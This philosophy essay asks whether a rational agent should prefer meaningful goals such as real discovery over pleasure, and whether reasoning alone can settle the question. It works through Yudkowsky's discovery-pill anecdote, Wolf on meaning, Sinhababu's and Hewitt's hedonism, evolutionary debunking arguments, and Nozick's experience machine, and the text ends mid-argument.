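# Should a Rational Agent Prefer Meaningful Goals to Pleasure, and Can Reasoning Alone Show It?

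## The two questions and the terms they need

Hedonism is a family of views about pleasure and pain. Some hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain move people to act, and others that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* traces the history from Plato, who objected that a life of nothing but pleasure would be the life of an oyster, to Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives a person floating in a tank any experiences they like. Opponents of hedonism think that some goals are worth achieving for themselves, whatever pleasure they bring. Much of the dispute is about whether a rational agent should prefer more pleasure or a goal that seems worth achieving, and whether the agent could work that out just by thinking.

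### The discovery pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human rationality, tells of such a choice in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had argued in a talk that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with a simulation of it. Yudkowsky went up to him afterwards and said that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real scientific work could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said that he would therefore make sure never to take them. Each man surprised the other. (The story is Yudkowsky's, and Stock might have put his own side differently.)

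Stock and Yudkowsky disagreed about motivation, not about what the pill would do. Stock assumed that scientists do science for the joy of it, so anything that gives them more of that joy gives them more of what they wanted. Yudkowsky assumed that a person can want to discover something, and enjoy doing so, without wanting the discovery for the sake of the enjoyment.

He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but argues that a result of an action need not be the only reason for it. Someone who takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post is glad to lose the headache, but may also be taking it to get the post written. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision, not just that it is usually the most important one. He adds that if people only wanted a warm glow, it would be hard to explain how they could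 care about each other except as a means to it.

But he sees no value in a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room, because nobody is there to look at them. He wants a real discovery together with a person who takes joy in it. He concludes that he has "a lot of terminal values, none of them strictly reducible to anything else", including happiness, art, science, love and freedom.

The case needs two assumptions before it can test anything. The first is that nobody else stands to gain from the person's real discoveries, because helping others is an excellent reason to refuse the pill but is irrelevant to this dispute. The second is that the pill works. One commenter under the essay doubted that it could, because the person would look for their accomplishment and find none. If he is right, the pill would also have to supply a false belief or stop the person from looking.

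The first question is whether refusing the pill is more rational than taking it. The second is whether reasoning alone could persuade someone who did not already care about discovery to refuse it.

The essay does less to answer either question than it seems to. Yudkowsky reports what he values, and Stock apparently values something else. Their exchange doesn't show that either is mistaken, and neither persuaded the other. Another commenter, whom the other readers call Toby, objected that Yudkowsky had set out to ask whether people *should* care about the things that make them happy, apart from the happiness, and had shown only that he does.

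The two questions can also have different answers. Most people learned the multiplication table from a teacher rather than a proof, and it is still correct. A preference for discovery might likewise come from upbringing and still be the right one to have. Conversely, careful reasoning from a false premise can lead to a preference that nobody ought to have.

Calling a choice "more rational" can mean that reason permits it or that reason requires it. The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that a person can be fully justified in serving something worthy of love even when this is best neither for her nor for the world. On that view, refusing the pill can be reasonable, but it does not follow that taking it would be a mistake. The claim that reason *requires* refusal needs a further argument.

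### Ends and two kinds of rationality

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky and other writers on internet forums call it a terminal value or terminal goal. An instrumental end is something a person wants only because it helps bring about something else. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay defending hedonism, gives the example of a cake, which is good because it produces a pleasant taste. The same thing can be both kinds of end. Yudkowsky wants to be rid of his headache for its own sake, and presumably also because he writes better without it.

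The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire basic if a person has it regardless of what else she thinks its object might bring about. This suggests a rough test for final ends. If the scientist would still want to make discoveries even if they brought her no joy, discovery is one of her final ends.

Passing the test shows only what she wants. Dietz (2021) distinguishes "intrinsic desire", which is wanting something for its own sake, from "intrinsic value", which is being valuable for its own sake. Yudkowsky's list of terminal values is a list of things he intrinsically desires. Stock could accept that he desires all of them and still wonder whether they are worth desiring.

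Rationality can be divided in a similar way. Instrumental rationality is taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. A scientist who wants only the joy, and knows that the pill gives more of it than the laboratory does, is instrumentally irrational if he refuses the pill. So is a scientist who wants to find something out but takes the pill instead of running the experiment. Instrumental rationality therefore requires opposite choices of Stock and Yudkowsky, and both can be fully rational in this sense.

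The requirement may give even less guidance than that. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a widely discussed reading on which it requires only that ends and means fit together. The scientist who wants only joy and refuses the pill could then satisfy the requirement by taking the pill or by ceasing to want only joy, and it would not favour either option.

Anyone who says that one of the two *ends* is the better one to have must appeal to substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons, including any reasons to have some final ends and not others. Instrumentalists, who often trace their view to David Hume, deny that there are reasons of that last kind. But as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, a follower of Hume can still criticise one of a person's ends by pointing to her others, as when a taste for leisure gets in the way of a career she cares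 about more. An instrumentalist could tell a particular scientist that the pill would deprive her of something else she wants, but not that she ought to want that other thing.

### Two kinds of hedonism

Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and the avoidance of pain ultimately motivate people. Prudential hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain in themselves make a life better or worse for the person living it. The two claims are easy to confuse. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, opened his main work on ethics by declaring that pleasure and pain determine what people do and show them what they ought to do.

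Toby's comments under Yudkowsky's essay include examples of how either psychological or prudential hedonism could be true while the other is false. Suppose a man helps his lover because he loves her, with no thought of what he will get out of it. Psychological hedonism is false of him, but prudential hedonism may still be true, and the pleasure his love brings him may be the only thing that makes his life go well. (Helping her out of love may even bring him more pleasure than helping her for the sake of pleasure would. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick discussed this problem, that aiming at pleasure can be a poor way to get it, which is one form of the "paradox of hedonism".) Now suppose people are built to pursue only their own happiness, but the best life for them would be profound but not happy. Then psychological hedonism is true and prudential hedonism is false.

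Toby accepted prudential hedonism but rejected psychological hedonism. He concluded, oddly but coherently, that a person might fight to avoid taking the pill even though her life would go better if someone slipped it into her drink. On this view, Yudkowsky is sincere in refusing the pill but would be better off taking it.

Showing that refusing the pill would also be irrational takes another premise, which Wolf calls rational egoism. This is the thesis that people are rational only insofar as they seek to maximise their own welfare, and she thinks ordinary life is full of counterexamples. She visits her brother in hospital and spends a depressing hour watching him be irritable and in pain. She does not believe the visit is good for her, or that duty demands it. She goes out of love, and it would be strange to call her irrational. So even if prudential hedonism is true, it leaves open whether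 the scientist should take the pill, because it settles only what is best for her, and she may have reasons to do something else.

### What "meaningful" can mean

Someone who turns down the pill to do science may say the real work is more meaningful. At a minimum, this means she pursues the goal because she sees it as worth achieving in itself, not for the feeling it brings. Theories differ on whether the goal must also actually be worth achieving.

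Wolf thinks it must. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which requires a person to love something worthy of love and do something about it. A man who happily smokes pot all day loves something that isn't worthy of love. An assembly-line worker may know that his work is useful but get nothing from it, so he lacks the love that meaning requires. Accidental benefits don't make a life more meaningful either, as when the pot smoker's fumes happen to ease the pain of a sick neighbour he cares nothing about.

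The purely subjective alternative drops the requirement of worth. Wolf calls it the Fulfillment View, on which a life is meaningful if you find your passion and pursue it, whatever it is. She tests it with a case from the philosopher Richard Taylor. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor imagines that they take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. He thinks this turns a wretched existence into a good one. Wolf replies that the work is as pointless as it ever was, and that the substance must have either made Sisyphus see something in stone-rolling that is not there or dulled his mind so that he no longer notices what is missing.

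Sisyphus's drug resembles Stock's pill, and it shows how much depends on the definition of meaning. Wolf points out that the Fulfillment View is a form of hedonism, because on that view only the quality of experience matters. If meaning is just the feeling of fulfilment, a pill that produces the feeling also provides meaning, so the scientist who refuses it for the sake of meaning is confused.

A view can be subjective without having that result. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) describes the standard kind of subjectivism, on which some things are good for people because of their attitudes towards them. For example, having a cat is good for a person who loves cats. But she loves the cat itself, and a pill that made her feel as if she had one would leave her without it. Similarly, discovery might be worth having for a scientist only because of her own attitude towards it, but she would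 still have to discover something to get it.

Yudkowsky and Wolf use the word "objective" differently. When Yudkowsky asks for an objective component, he means that the discovery has to be real. Wolf means that the activity has to be worth doing. One of her examples is a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. His copies are real, but she does not think they give his life meaning.

Meaning and pleasure are compatible. Wolf regards fulfilment as a high-quality pleasure, and a life spent on projects one loves will usually contain a good deal of it. But the same projects bring strain and disappointment (her examples include writing a book and caring for an ailing friend), and they use up time and money that could go on things that are merely fun. When the meaningful life is also the more pleasant one, a hedonist and an opponent will both recommend it, so they disagree only when the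 meaningful goal brings less pleasure overall. Stock's pill is useful because it ensures that the meaningful goal does bring less.

### Four ways of coming to have an end

Suppose that a person does not care about discovery at all. How might she come to?

She might deduce that discovery is worth pursuing from premises she accepts, but it is hard to see where those premises would come from. Facts about the pill are not enough, since Stock and Yudkowsky agreed on those. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that some followers of Kant believe an agent commits itself to certain principles by willing anything at all. If one of those principles favoured discovery over the joy of discovery, the deduction would work for everyone.

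She might reflect on what she already values. Perhaps she hates being fooled, and realises that a feeling of discovery without a real discovery would fool her. Philosophers disagree about how much such reflection can achieve. Internalists about reasons think that practical reasoning only works out what a person's existing motives commit her to, so it cannot move someone with no relevant motive. Externalists think that reflecting on the reasons there are can give her a new motive. Reflection may also not lead her to prefer discovery. Neil Sinhababu and Roger Crisp, two contemporary defenders of hedonism, argue that only pleasure clearly has value.

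She might learn it from experience. A student who takes a laboratory job for the money may find after a year that she badly wants to know how the experiment comes out. John Stuart Mill used experience to rank pleasures. He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that most people who have known both prefer. His test could rank the joy of discovery above the joy of a hot bath, but because it compares only pleasures, it doesn't rank discovery itself above pleasure.

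Or someone might teach her. Wolf mentions the community service that many schools require, and that children do before a bar or bat mitzvah. Adults hope that a child who tries it will come to care. Wolf notes that the results range from no effect to a lasting commitment. Her example also combines teaching with experience, since the adults impose the service and then rely on the experience to make the child care.

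Deduction and reflection are reasoning in the ordinary sense. Experience and teaching are not, although both can supply material to reason about later. The main positions divide over the pill like this:

| Position | Is refusing the pill more rational? | Could reasoning alone lead someone to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection leads to pleasure alone (Sinhababu, Crisp) | No, if the pill really gives more pleasure | No; good reasoning leads towards the pill |
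| Reflection shows more than pleasure to be worth wanting (Plato, Nozick) | It can be, because the pill leaves out something of value | Yes, by thinking about what the pill leaves out |
| Reason cannot choose final ends (Hume's followers) | Only for someone whose other ends the pill would frustrate | Only by way of something the person already wants |
| Pleasure-seekers do better with other goals (Sidgwick's paradox) | Not for a pill that gives more pleasure than any such goal; often yes in ordinary life | It can show that having the goal would pay, which is not yet having it |
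| The preference has to be learned (Mill's experienced judges, on one reading) | Yes, if those who know both kinds of life prefer discovery | No; experience or upbringing has to come first |

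## The view that reflection leads to pleasure alone

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC that pleasure is the goal of life, based part of his case on how newborns behave. In Cicero's account of the argument, every animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain from birth, before anyone has taught it anything. Historians call this the cradle argument. If we desire pleasure from birth and come to desire honour or learning only later, the later desires seem to come from parents and neighbours. Someone who wants to know what is worth having should then be suspicious of them.

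The argument is weak by itself. The Stoics, a rival school, disputed the observation. Seneca pointed out that a baby learning to stand falls over, cries and tries again, which is hard to explain if it seeks only pleasure. Even if babies do want only pleasure, a preference that people learn later can still be correct, just as the multiplication table is correct although people have to learn it.

Henry Sidgwick appealed to what educated adults would conclude on calm reflection. In *The Methods of Ethics* he asked readers to consider why people value things like knowledge, beauty and virtue. He thought they would agree that none of these has value apart from any relation to someone's consciousness, and that they could justify the importance they attach to such things only by pointing to the happiness of conscious beings.

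Yudkowsky accepts the claim about consciousness, as his example of the unwatched screensaver shows, but rejects the claim about happiness. These positions are consistent, because a discovery might be worthless unless someone is aware of it and still be worth more than the awareness alone. Sidgwick's argument therefore depends on what people conclude when they reflect on happiness, and many careful people reach a different conclusion from his.

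### Sinhababu's reliability argument

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive but thinks moral intuition is too unreliable for this to matter. He builds an argument for giving up every moral belief, then tries to show that one belief survives it.

Sinhababu assumes that morality is objective, so that whenever two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong. People have disagreed a great deal. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu also cites disagreement about slavery, the treatment of animals, sexual morality and genocide.

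One might reply that these people shared our basic values and were just misinformed about the facts. Sinhababu answers that the factual errors are often rationalisations. A man who already thinks that men should rule will find it easy to believe that women are less intelligent.

So there is a lot of moral error, and ordinary intuition must produce much of it, because it produces most moral beliefs. Philosophers usually try to improve on intuition through reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. But if the judgements were bad to begin with, making them fit doesn't help. Analysing moral concepts is more reliable, but it only shows how the concepts relate to each other (if an act is wrong, it can't also be right), not that anything is good.

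Sinhababu compares our position to that of someone in the twelfth century who hears that every culture has its own account of how the universe began. He thinks this person should have no opinion until somebody finds a reliable method.

He believes there is one for ethics, which he calls phenomenal introspection. This means attending to an experience to see what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can attend to her experience of yellow and notice that it is bright. Sinhababu thinks she can attend to a pleasure in the same way and notice that it is good. When he has doubts about this, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again. When people believe that sexual pleasure is bad, he suspects that guilt or disgust produced the belief. Because other people's pleasure feels the way his does, he infers that it is good too, so the argument favours everyone's pleasure and not just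 his own.

Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023) reduces the case to three premises:

1. How reliable a process is depends on how probable it is that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable at producing moral beliefs.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

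The first premise lets him quantify how much to trust a belief. If 954 of every 1,000 beliefs from a process are true, and we know nothing else about one of them, we should give it a probability of 95.4%.

He supports the second by induction, arguing that introspection is accurate about non-moral features of experience, such as how loud a sound seems, so we should expect it to be accurate about goodness too. He compares this to Galileo trusting his telescope when he pointed it at Jupiter because it had proved accurate about distant things on Earth.

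The word "independently" in the third premise excludes believing a moral claim because someone else asserts it or inferring one moral claim from another. Both methods can yield true moral beliefs, but only if someone already has some.

The same argument applies to Stock's pill. The scientist's conviction that a real discovery is worth more than a simulated one comes from a process with a very poor record, unlike her conviction that the joy is good. If she keeps only the values for which she has good evidence, the joy counts in favor of taking the pill and nothing counts against it.

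### Goodness as a feeling

We can find goodness in a pleasure through introspection only if goodness is something we can feel. Sharon Hewitt (2008) argues that it is in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*. She thinks all our positive experiences share a felt quality, and that this quality is intrinsic goodness. On her view, people get the concept of goodness from feeling it, much as they get the concept of red from seeing red, and objects and actions are good only if they help bring about experiences with that quality. She later developed the theory in a book under the name Sharon Hewitt Rawlette.

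Her list of positive experiences includes pleasure, peacefulness, and the feeling that life is meaningful. So she values a meaningful life for the feeling it gives, and a pill that reproduced that feeling exactly would reproduce the value as well.

Her main evidence is about pain. Patients on morphine or oxycodone often report that they still feel the pain but no longer care about it. Doctors have seen the same thing after lobotomies and after damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Some philosophers take this as proof that pain isn't bad in itself, because the sensation remains when the badness goes. Christine Korsgaard similarly argues that a pain bothers you less if you lie down and stop fighting it, although the sensation hasn't changed.

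Sharon Street turns the point into a dilemma. Suppose a woman comes to enjoy a sensation that used to hurt her. A person who thinks pain is objectively bad can insist that the sensation is still bad, which is hard to believe. Or he can say it no longer counts as pain because she no longer minds it, but then the badness seems to depend on her attitude after all.

Hewitt replies that minding a pain is itself an experience, and that its felt quality is the bad part. Morphine removes that quality and leaves the rest of the pain. This is a good answer to Street, because it explains how an enjoyed sensation could be harmless without making badness a matter of opinion. But the medical evidence can't show that Hewitt is right, because a patient on morphine who stops caring about her pain loses both the unpleasant feeling, which Hewitt identifies with badness, and the attitude of dislike, which Street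 ties badness to.

### Whether pleasure is good or only feels good

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts nearly all of this psychology for the sake of argument, including that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we know how it feels with unusual directness. He then imagines a nihilist, someone who thinks that nothing matters, accepting it too. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, but he hasn't agreed that it *is* good, in the sense that anybody ought to promote it. "Feels good" describes an experience, and a person can accept the description without drawing any conclusion about what to do.

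Whether a hedonist can get from one to the other depends on what goodness is. Non-naturalists think it is something over and above the natural world. If so, Carlsmith doesn't see how experience could detect it. Suppose this extra property belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure. A hot bath would feel exactly as it does now, and everyone would still believe it was good. The hedonist can say we have a special faculty for perceiving the extra property, but then her opponents can say the same faculty shows them the value of autonomy or discovery.

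Suppose instead that goodness is part of the natural world and is the same thing as pleasure. Anyone who introspects on pleasure is then introspecting on goodness. But she also needs to know that the two are the same, and she can't learn that by paying closer attention to her pleasures.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a physicist called Phoebe, who has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant life but fill it with false physics. A neighbour drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell, who sees this from across the street, is sure that it is wrong and also sure that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. Why should he give up the first conviction and keep the second?

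The hedonist tells Wendell that he is directly acquainted with the pleasantness of his bath, and Wendell agrees. She then claims that goodness is pleasantness by definition, but this is a theory about a concept, and Wendell can doubt it even while experiencing the pleasantness.

Hewitt expected resistance here. G. E. Moore had argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", it would be silly to ask whether pleasure is good, and it doesn't seem silly. Hewitt answers that the question seems open partly because we confuse what is good in itself with what is good all things considered. A pleasure might lead to a hangover, so we can reasonably ask whether to have it. This must explain some of the resistance, but it can't explain Yudkowsky's. His case assumes that the pill works and harms nobody else, and he still doesn't think the pleasure settles the matter.

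Sinhababu has a more ambitious reply, which he gives most fully in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*. He argues that pleasure and goodness are identical, as follows:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings.
2. Something should please a being if and only if it would make that being's pleasure accurate.
3. The only thing that would make pleasure accurate for all such beings is pleasure.

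The idea of an accurate pleasure depends on Sinhababu's view that feelings like hope and horror represent the world, as vision does. Someone who sees a triangle sees accurately if there is a triangle in front of her. He suggests that accuracy is resemblance. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and empathy is accurate if I feel what my friend feels. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when it is directed at something pleasant. If this works, introspection on pleasure does detect moral value, because moral value is simply pleasure.

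The appeal to resemblance is a problem because something can represent a thing without resembling it. The word "triangle" represents triangles but has no corners. Sinhababu prefers resemblance because he wants a standard that would be the same for every possible being, regardless of culture or upbringing, and he thinks nothing else in nature can provide one. This gives people who already believe in a universal, natural moral standard some reason to treat pleasure as the leading candidate, but those who aren't sure such a standard exists can question whether anything has to meet that description.

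Even if our scientist accepts the whole argument, it doesn't follow that she should take the pill. Sinhababu separates goodness from reasons for action, and thinks ethics went wrong when it took such reasons as its foundation. His conclusion is about what everyone should *hope* for. He also describes a view, associated with Hume, on which people's reasons for action come from their desires. If that view is right, a scientist who wants real discoveries has a reason to refuse the pill even if pleasure is the only good.

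As Sinhababu describes his position, Roger Crisp believes that well-being consists in pleasure and that all reasons for action are reasons to promote well-being. On this view, refusing the pill would be a mistake when nobody else is affected. But Crisp relies on intuition for the principle that people have an ultimate reason to advance their own well-being, and Sinhababu's argument from disagreement is a reason not to trust intuition. A hedonist who wants to criticise the scientist's choice, and not just her hopes, therefore can't easily combine Crisp's principle with Sinhababu's argument.

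### From "pleasure is good" to "only pleasure is good"

Lukas Gloor, who doubts that there are objective moral truths, thinks that "pleasure is good" covers two very different claims. The first is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it. Hardly anyone would dispute this. The second is much more controversial. It says that everyone should try to get as much pleasure as possible, that it is a mistake not to value every pleasure, and that no experience without pleasure is worth having. Gloor doesn't see how anybody could establish the second claim by noticing how pleasure feels.

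He offers himself as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would prefer a short, easy life to working hard to gain millions of happy years. He says this isn't laziness, since he will work hard for other people and for relationships that mean something to him. He also doesn't think he experiences pleasure differently from the people who disagree with him.

Sinhababu's case against other values rests on his premise that nothing besides introspection reliably produces moral beliefs, not on introspection itself. In the earlier paper he concluded that we should doubt other values, but he did not deny them. In the later one he makes the stronger claim that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and it's not clear that he has justified it.

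Introspection can examine only experience, so if a real discovery had some value beyond the experience of making it, introspection would never find it. Failing to find such value this way is therefore no evidence that it doesn't exist. Sinhababu compares his conclusion to the discovery that water is H2O, which scientists accepted without testing all the water in the world. But a chemist who tests a sample of water might find that it contains something else, while nobody could find a good outside experience by introspecting.

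Sinhababu could fairly ask how anyone would find such a good. He admits that another reliable process may produce a small share of our moral beliefs, but he wants evidence for it, perhaps that it produces true beliefs about non-moral matters. Defenders of intuition can offer some, because they think we use the same faculty in mathematics and logic. Sinhababu replies that a good record elsewhere doesn't make a process reliable on a topic where it plainly fails. For example, testimony is generally reliable, but that is no reason to believe a compulsive gambler about the next spin of the roulette wheel.

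Sinhababu's reply is good, but he needs to be careful with it, because introspection's good record depends partly on how he explains disagreement. He thinks that introspection escapes the gambler's problem because it never produces conflicting verdicts about pleasure. When people do disagree about the value of pleasure, he attributes the disagreement to guilt, disgust or some other process. A defender of discovery could similarly say that intuition clearly favours understanding the world, and that people who see no value in it are tired or have had bad teachers. Sinhababu needs to explain why he may sort the verdicts in this way but she may not.

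Sinhababu's examples of moral disagreement also mostly concern how people treat one another. They are strong evidence against trusting anyone's instincts about whom it is permissible to kill, but they show less about whether it is worth knowing how the universe began. The two kinds of belief might come from the same unreliable process or from different ones, and Sinhababu acknowledges that philosophers have no agreed way of telling such processes apart.

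Gloor suspects that people hold this view mainly because they believe in objective morality. If you believe that one theory is correct for everybody, and people's intuitions conflict, a simple theory that overrides most of those intuitions becomes more attractive. Without that belief, neither Yudkowsky, with his long list of terminal values, nor Stock, with his short one, has to be wrong. Sinhababu openly assumes that there is one correct theory, saying that he can't do justice in the paper to views on which moral disagreement involves no error and setting them aside.

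### Whether evolution explains pleasure away too

A debunking argument is an objection to a belief based on its origins. If the cause of a belief has no connection with whether it is true, the person who holds it has no justification for it unless she can find other support. Hedonists can argue that if natural selection or upbringing explains why people value honour, family loyalty or achievement, perhaps a careful reasoner should give up those values.

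The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made a selective argument of this kind in 2012, which Bramble (2017) summarizes clearly in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. They argue that evolution can explain many common moral beliefs, such as the belief that incest between consenting adult siblings is wrong. But they don't think it can explain belief in universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters as much as anyone else's. An ancestor who believed that would have spent food and effort on strangers and left fewer descendants. They suggest that reason evolved because it solved practical problems, and that creatures who had it then couldn't help noticing some truths that were of no use to them.

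This argument defends impartiality, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for hedonism. You can accept universal benevolence without knowing what is good for people. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit this, and also that evolution may well explain our beliefs about well-being.

Kahane thinks the admission is disastrous for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, because if evolution explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad. He quotes Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would have if it relished the feeling of its bones breaking. De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none of them is worse off than the others. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader so great. He says that when they find out they were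 all brainwashed, they shouldn't go back to the disagreement.

In a passage that Bramble quotes, Kahane suggests that the views of well-being most likely to survive debunking are strange ones, such as the view that well-being consists in "ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths". Natural selection did not favor such contemplation, so a reasoner who discarded every value with an evolutionary explanation might end up closer to Yudkowsky's preference for making real discoveries than to Stock's pill.

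De Lazari-Radek and Singer went on to defend hedonistic utilitarianism in their 2014 book, *The point of view of the universe*. According to Curbera Luis's review, they combine it with a non-naturalist view of ethics that relies on intuition. This leaves them open to Carlsmith's point that other people can have intuitions too.

Sinhababu and Ben Bramble each try to show that debunking arguments don't undermine our beliefs about the value of pleasure and pain. Sinhababu argues that selection favoured accurate introspection, because an animal that couldn't tell what it was experiencing would form useless beliefs about its surroundings. On his account, the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of a process that evolved to be accurate. This is plausible for beliefs about what an experience is like, since an animal gains by knowing that it is in pain and by avoiding whatever hurts. But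 it is hard to see what more it would gain by being right about whether pain is *objectively* bad. There is therefore no particular reason to think that selection made introspection accurate about that, and the argument still doesn't get from "feels good" to "is good".

Bramble questions the evolutionary story. He points out that an animal that already hates pain will avoid injury whether or not it believes that pain is bad for it, so the hatred is what needs explaining. Street and Kahane assume that injury was always painful and that selection weeded out the animals that didn't mind. Bramble suggests that every creature may instead have hated pain from the beginning, because pain really is bad and even a simple creature can sense this. Injury might not have hurt at first. Mutations would then have made some animals feel pain when injured, and those animals would have survived because they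 already hated the feeling.

He recognises that pain and the hatred of it might instead have evolved together, as an efficient way of keeping animals out of many kinds of danger. In that case the debunkers would be right. He thinks this unlikely, because any feeling could have served that purpose, yet pain in particular seems to deserve our hatred.

Bramble has shown that the usual story takes something for granted. But he gives no biological evidence for his own version, and he prefers it because pain strikes us as worth hating, which is the impression Street was trying to explain away.

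Even if Bramble is right about pain, the pill is a harder case. The scientist already enjoys her life, and Stock is offering her one that she would enjoy more. Bramble says that similar points apply to pleasure, but it is easier to believe that a burn calls for relief than that a good day at work calls for a better one.

### What reasoning could remove

If the hedonists are right, people don't reason their way to preferring discovery over the joy of discovery. They learn the preference from their family or teachers, or inherit a disposition towards it. Only later do they reason about what supports the preference, and they find nothing. Sinhababu gives an example of how a value could spread without being true. If everyone agrees that people should provide for their elderly parents, this may be because parents have so much influence over what their children learn.

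But the scientist loses only a belief in this way. Sinhababu warns that hedonism will go on feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same to someone who knows how it works. He also argues, in the later essay, that moral beliefs by themselves don't change what people want. His evidence is the repeated failure of attempts to make gay people heterosexual, including people who sincerely believed that being heterosexual would be morally better. So a scientist who found his argument convincing might conclude that only the joy is good, but still want the discovery and turn down the pill. Something other than the argument would have to make her want the pill.

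## The view that reflection shows more than pleasure to be worth wanting

Sidgwick expected calm reflection to lead people to favour pleasure. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates uses it to lead a hedonist, Protarchus, away from that view. He asks Protarchus whether he would be content to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures, and Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then describes that life without memory, judgement or calculation. Protarchus could not remember ever having enjoyed himself, tell that he was enjoying himself now, or work out that he would enjoy himself tomorrow. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, and Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

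Socrates also describes a life of thought without any pleasure, and Protarchus doesn't want that either. They agree that a life combining thought and pleasure is better than both. They had already agreed that anyone who has *the* good needs nothing more, so if adding thought improves a life of pleasure, pleasure is not the good.

A hedonist can reasonably reply that memory and anticipation are great sources of pleasure, and that Protarchus may not want the oyster's life because he can't believe it is very pleasant. He may also doubt that a creature feels any pleasure if it doesn't notice any. The hedonist can say she meant pleasure one is aware of.

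G. E. Moore discussed this passage in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and thought the reply did not save hedonism. His test was to imagine a thing existing alone and ask how good it would be. Moore thought that a world containing only awareness of pleasure, without knowledge, love or beauty, would not be very good, however much pleasure there was, and that adding those other things would improve it. If pleasure were the only good, adding them could help only by bringing more pleasure.

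Moore also imagined a person who spends eternity looking at beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, though neither the scenery nor the people exist. He judged a universe containing only this person to be much worse than one in which both were real.

Moore believed that something could be good without being good for anyone in particular, so a prudential hedonist can agree that his second universe is better and still deny that the person in it is any better off. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, contrasts Moore's approach with his own interest in what makes a person's life go well. Moore even thought it better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one if nobody could ever see either. Yudkowsky's screensaver is a small version of the same case, and he reached the opposite verdict.

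### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine avoids this difficulty because it is about a person's own life. He described it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). You float in a tank while the machine stimulates your brain to give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. If you run out of ideas, you can choose from a library of suggestions drawn from biographies and improved by novelists and psychologists. You won't remember plugging in, so you will believe it is all really happening. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply machines to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

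In the earlier version of the experience machine thought experiment, people choose two years of experiences at a time and come out of the machine to choose the next two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the later version, because a person might refuse the earlier offer just to avoid the misery of coming out, which is consistent with hedonism.

Nozick expected most readers to say no, and most people who have answered surveys do. In the earlier book he suggested that this is because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and often we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. Arpaly's example in *Desire and Meaning in Life* is Marcia, who follows the Boston Red Sox through decades of defeats that make her miserable. When they finally win the World Series, she declares that it was all worth it. The victory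 pleases her because she wants the team to win. Saying that she wants them to win for the sake of the pleasure would reverse cause and effect, although Arpaly adds that a typical fan will come to want the pleasure as well.

We also want to be a certain kind of person, and Nozick called someone floating in the tank an "indeterminate blob". There is no fact about whether he is brave or kind, so plugging in is a kind of suicide. The machine would also confine us to a world people have made, when we might want contact with something deeper.

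Nozick then imagined more machines to see whether they would supply what was missing. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever kind of person you wanted to be. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He thought we would still be reluctant to use them, because we want to live our own lives and not have machines do it for us.

Greg Stock's pill takes away less than the tank does. The scientist who swallows it keeps her friends and is as brave or as kind as before. But she no longer discovers anything, so her wish to do things is a reason against taking the pill too. Yudkowsky's story leaves vague whether she wants to make the discovery herself or only wants it to be made. If the result machine made it for her and published it under her name, the discovery would be real, but she might still feel cheated because she had wanted to make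 it herself.

### Two ways to argue from the machine

It is easy to turn the thought experiment into a bad argument. Silverstein finds one in Nozick's text:

1. We care about things besides how our lives feel from the inside.
2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters about it.
3. So there is more to a good life than feeling happy.

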